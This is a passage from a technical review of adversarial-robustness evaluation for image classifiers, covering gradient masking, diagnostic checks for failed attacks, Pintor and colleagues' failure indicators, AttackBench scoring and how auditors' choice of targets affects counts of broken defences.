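Diffusion-based purifiers raise both problems again, because they are random and require a long computation that is hard to differentiate. According to Talluri's 2026 review, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and drawn too few random samples. Once they corrected both, the purifiers' robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate evaluation with the DiffHammer framework gave the same result. Talluri also reports that an attack designed for imbalanced gradients outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

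Adversarial training has held up better in this period too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as still robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not protect against other kinds of perturbation.

### Diagnostic tests

A tester can look for signs of a failed search without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five, each based on a comparison that should have a predictable result if the attack is working.

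**A larger budget should not reduce the attack's success**, because every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. FGSM always takes the full step, so its success can fall as ε grows even on an ordinary network, as it did on the ImageNet-10 photographs. Such a fall is therefore little evidence about an iterated attack. The test can also miss a failure. With the differentiable front end, accuracy fell as ε grew, but much too slowly. A tester who carries successes over from smaller budgets will get a steadily falling accuracy curve however well or badly the attack works.

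**An unbounded attack should always succeed.** With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can turn any image into one from another class. Models with the front end kept their accuracy above zero even at ε = 1, so they failed this test. But an attack may succeed with very large perturbations and still fail within the normal budget. Attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere produced cat-like images that gave this kind of false reassurance.

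**Iterated attacks should beat single steps.** An iterated attack can correct its direction, so if it does worse than a single step, it has probably got stuck. It may also have had too few steps to reach the perturbation limit, in which case the result doesn't indicate a problem with the model. Comparing the two attacks doesn't reveal failures that affect both equally. On Atzmon's saturated model, PGD with cross-entropy passed this test by doing slightly better than FGSM, but both missed most of the adversarial examples.

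**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** As with SPSA, if a black-box attack does better, the gradient attack missed adversarial examples, but the number may be small. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack beat every gradient attack on an MNIST model by 0.9 points, even though a verifier had proved nearly all of the model's apparent robustness. Black-box attacks can also be much weaker than gradient attacks. Square Attack left 76% accuracy on the ordinary ResNet-18 ensemble that PGD had reduced to 2%, so a tester who relied on black-box attacks to reveal masking in such an ensemble would probably see nothing wrong. Transfer attacks are a weak comparison too, because Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. They therefore usually cannot refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

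**If random sampling finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the PGD search was poor.** Random perturbations barely move the logits in high dimensions, so even 100,000 of them should not succeed where PGD fails. For the same reason, finding no adversarial example this way is no reassurance. Randomised classifiers can also cause false alarms by misclassifying an image by chance. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined misclassified unperturbed test images 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted the same image repeatedly.

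Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a test that can show an attack is too weak without comparing it to another attack. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every input has a nearby adversarial example by construction, then checks whether the original attack finds these examples. The attack used to evaluate Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed only 60% of the time, which showed that it was too weak before anyone had built a better one. However, replacing the last layer may also remove some of the problems that make an attack fail. If the original network had enormous logits, for example, the retrained one might not, and an attack that fails on the original because of saturation could pass the test.

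### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these ideas into automatic checks on the attack's own progress.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more within a distance of 0.001 | Averaging the gradient |
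| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Keeping the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total progress | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute model but not the target | A loss that covers the full defence |
| Unconstrained failure | An unbounded attack fails | A different loss |

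Silent success was a common programming error in which an attack found an adversarial point but returned a later one that was not adversarial. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries, which always returned the last point.

They re-tested several defences on 100 images each. The corrected attack applied whichever remedies the indicators called for.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | Corrected attack |
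|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence ran PGD for only 10 steps. Running it for 100 reduced accuracy to 0%, so the original result had little to do with a difficult loss surface. The ratio loss was designed to avoid saturation, but it saturated and failed on deep neural rejection because the scores were nearly equal and its denominator became tiny. Deep neural rejection's first author also worked on this audit.

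No indicator triggered on an undefended network or on one adversarially trained model, and Pintor and colleagues considered both evaluations sound. The unconstrained-failure indicator triggered on all six of the other robust models they tested, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That seems too strong for most of them, because an attack that gets stuck far outside the usual budget may still search well inside it. One of the six models came from Carmon and colleagues. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein's best single attack left robust accuracy at 59.54%, and all four attacks together left it at 59.53%. The indicator is more worrying for a model by Stutz and colleagues, where the unbounded attack failed on all ten images and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 90%, far above the other five.

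The indicators can also miss failures. The first one checks for a gradient of exactly zero, but saturation can instead leave a small, misleading gradient. An attack that has settled on the wrong target class also looks stable and complete. Because Pintor and colleagues tried the unbounded attack on only ten images per model, they would miss a failure that affected 5% of images 60% of the time.

### Comparing attack programs and grading the failure

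*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks. Each implementation had the same limit on the combined number of forward and backward passes, and the benchmark kept the best adversarial example found during its run. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and the comparison uncovered five programming errors.

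AttackBench scores an attack over a whole range of budgets. Plot robust accuracy against ε, and let A be the area under the curve, so that a stronger attack has a smaller area. Let A* be the area for an ideal attack made of the smallest perturbation that any program found for each image. If ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack has broken every image, the score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

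The score is 1 for an attack that matches the ideal one and 0 for an attack that finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 8, areas of 3.6 for the attack and 2.7 for the ideal one give a score of 0.8.

The same score could measure how badly a given model hinders an attack. But the ideal attack includes only what the tested programs found, so if they all miss the same adversarial examples, a poor attack can still score 1. The overall ranking averages over models, so a complete failure on one model in ten lowers an attack's score by only 0.1.

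Masking can also be graded with continuous measures, including Gomes's cosine and linear error and the variation in the loss behind Pintor and colleagues' second indicator. All three describe the loss surface near an image but do not measure how many adversarial examples the attack missed. Talluri reports that a screening stage in his testing software correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That implies that 8% of the flagged configurations were false alarms, but it does not show how many masked models the screening passed.

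The simplest measure is the drop in robust accuracy when a better attack becomes available. The drop was 51 points for AutoAttack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere and 73 points for the adversarially trained ensemble with front ends. These figures are only minimums, and they depend on the attack as much as on the model. On the front-end ResNet-18, the drop was 88 points for PGD and only one point for Square Attack.

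### How auditors choose their targets

The meaning of a count of broken defences depends on how the auditors chose the defences. Athalye and colleagues took every paper from one conference that met their criteria, so their count of seven broken out of nine accurately describes that group. It is a very rough estimate for similar defences elsewhere. If the nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 97%.

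Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and did not drop any after seeing the results. However, when they believed two defences would fail in the same way, they kept only one, which suggests that they were already looking for weaknesses. The failure of all thirteen defences therefore does not estimate how often published defences fail. Croce and Hein could test only models they could obtain or retrain, and several researchers did not answer their requests. Pintor and colleagues chose most of their defences because earlier audits had already broken them. Their results show that the indicators respond to known mistakes, but not how often the indicators would detect unknown ones.

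Auditors also tend to choose defences that look suspicious because they claim high robustness without adversarial training, and failed attempts to break a defence are probably less likely to be published. Gradient masking may therefore be less common in ordinary classifiers than the broken defences in the literature suggest. Hardly anyone checks ordinary classifiers for it, because plain PGD usually breaks them.

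This selection does not weaken the individual results. A valid adversarial example shows that the defence is wrong on that image, however the auditor chose the defence. Selection can also strengthen the case for a defence that survives. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has been a standard target for years. Its reported accuracy under attack was 47.04%. Athalye and colleagues could not get below 47% when they tested the method in 2018, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 44.04% in 2020.
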